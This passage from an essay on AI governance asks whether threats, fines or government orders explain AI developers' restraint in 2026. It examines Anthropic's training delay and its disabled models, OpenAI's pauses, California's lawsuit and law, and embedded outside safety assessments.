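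A supporter of MAIM would have a much stronger case if Anthropic had written that a larger or faster project might provoke an attack on the company's data centers. Anthropic would then have been avoiding such a project because of how a rival would respond.

Competitors may have influenced Anthropic in another way. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top," in which a company attracts staff and customers by adopting safer practices, which leads others to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. A research center at Fudan University in Shanghai is more suspicious and sees Anthropic's position on safety as a way to strengthen its place in the market. On either view, the company is rewarded for restraint and nobody has threatened anyone.

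Amodei was also trying to influence Congress. He announced the delay alongside an outline for legislation, and presented the company's actions as first steps toward following it voluntarily. Anthropic may have hoped to show that the rules were practical, or to head off stricter ones. Fear of stricter rules would be a form of deterrence if lawmakers had made clear that restraint would spare the company from them. Drafts of the essay and the company's correspondence with lawmakers might show whether anyone at Anthropic believed it would.

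### When the government gives an order

Anthropic had already switched off its two newest models for everyone that year, under much heavier pressure. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to them. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had to rely on the company's description of it.

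This is compellence in Schelling's sense, because the models were already in use and the government wanted Anthropic to stop supplying them to foreigners. The company could have disobeyed but would have faced penalties, so it is easy to believe that the threat influenced it. That influence is also easy to observe, as Schelling expected of compellence.

The order might also have deterred other developers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export control law that worried developers and their customers. To show that this worry deterred anyone, a researcher would still have to find a company that changed a release because of the order, for example by holding back a model or asking the department for approval before anyone told it to.

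| Restraint in 2026 | Cause the evidence favors | What would point to deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic switches off two models (June) | A government order, which is compellence | Another developer changes its plans because of the order |
| OpenAI's first pause (late July) | Alarm at the attack on Hugging Face | Papers from July that give expected lawsuits as a reason |
| OpenAI's second pause (from September) | A gap in the controls on internet access | Papers that tie the pause to California's investigation |
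| Anthropic's delay (November to January) | A higher standard for security and alignment | Papers that predict an attack or a penalty if training went ahead |

### Would a fine change what developers do?

Legal penalties are the most ordinary threat developers face. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model. As passed in 2025, the law capped civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is probably far less than a frontier developer loses by delaying a model for two weeks.

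If the accusation is right, the law failed to deter OpenAI in this instance. It may still have led other companies to publish assessments they would otherwise have kept private. One violation can't show how many did, just as one bombing can't show how many bombers the guards turned away.

The threat grew during the autumn. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. In November California sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A researcher could check whether developers became more careful after the lawsuit, but that wouldn't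 by itself show that the lawsuit deterred them, because they were also learning from OpenAI's accidents and would probably have become more careful anyway.

A better test would use the reasoning Kessler and Levitt applied to California's sentencing law. It would compare safety practices that a law requires with similar ones it doesn't, before and after the law takes effect. If companies improved only the required practices, the law probably caused the improvement. Fear of a fine may not be the reason, though, since some companies obey laws because they think they should. Varying the size of the penalty while keeping the rule the same would help separate the two motives.

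OpenAI's documents would make part of this comparison easier. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers practices tied to legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act. The company has a separate Preparedness Framework, which it also uses for practices that go beyond the law. The judgment about Astra came under the Preparedness Framework, and this is slight evidence against a legal motive for the first pause. But a company may do more than the law requires in order to avoid a lawsuit or a stricter law.

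With so few large developers, statistical evidence of a law's effect would be fragile. Suppose a law covers six companies, and each had a 50 percent chance of publishing risk assessments that year without it. If the companies decided independently, the probability that all six would publish without the law would be only 1.6 percent, so seeing all six publish would be strong evidence that the law worked. But they don't decide independently, because they watch each other closely. If one company published for its own reasons and the other five copied it, the law would have had no effect.

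### What investigators can learn about companies

The small number of AI developers makes it easier to study their decisions one at a time. A researcher can name nearly every company able to train a frontier model, but can't name the people who will be in terrorist cells next year. Most of the companies' large decisions also leave records, such as board papers, budgets and messages between executives.

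However, nobody has a record of past bids for superintelligence from which to estimate how likely one would be without a threat of sabotage. Even if some state could have made a bid in each of the last three years, the absence of bids would prove little about deterrence. If the chance of a bid were as high as 63 percent a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of three years without one. If no state was yet capable of making a bid, those years are no evidence of deterrence.

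Investigators can also demand documents from companies, as California did with its subpoena, but not from militant groups. Outside experts may see some of the work directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a trial in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Anthropic has begun working with similar evaluators.

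These assessors may not learn much about the company's motives. Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as an employee, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the trial as much more restrictive. The assessors also have to judge whether the safeguards work, which they can do without asking why the company adopted them.

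Subpoenas may also fail to show that a company delayed a model for fear of a penalty. The company has probably asked its lawyers about the risk, and American law generally lets it keep their advice confidential. Courts may therefore see the engineers' messages about a faulty network control but never the memo about liability. Safety would then look like the only reason for the delay even when it was not.
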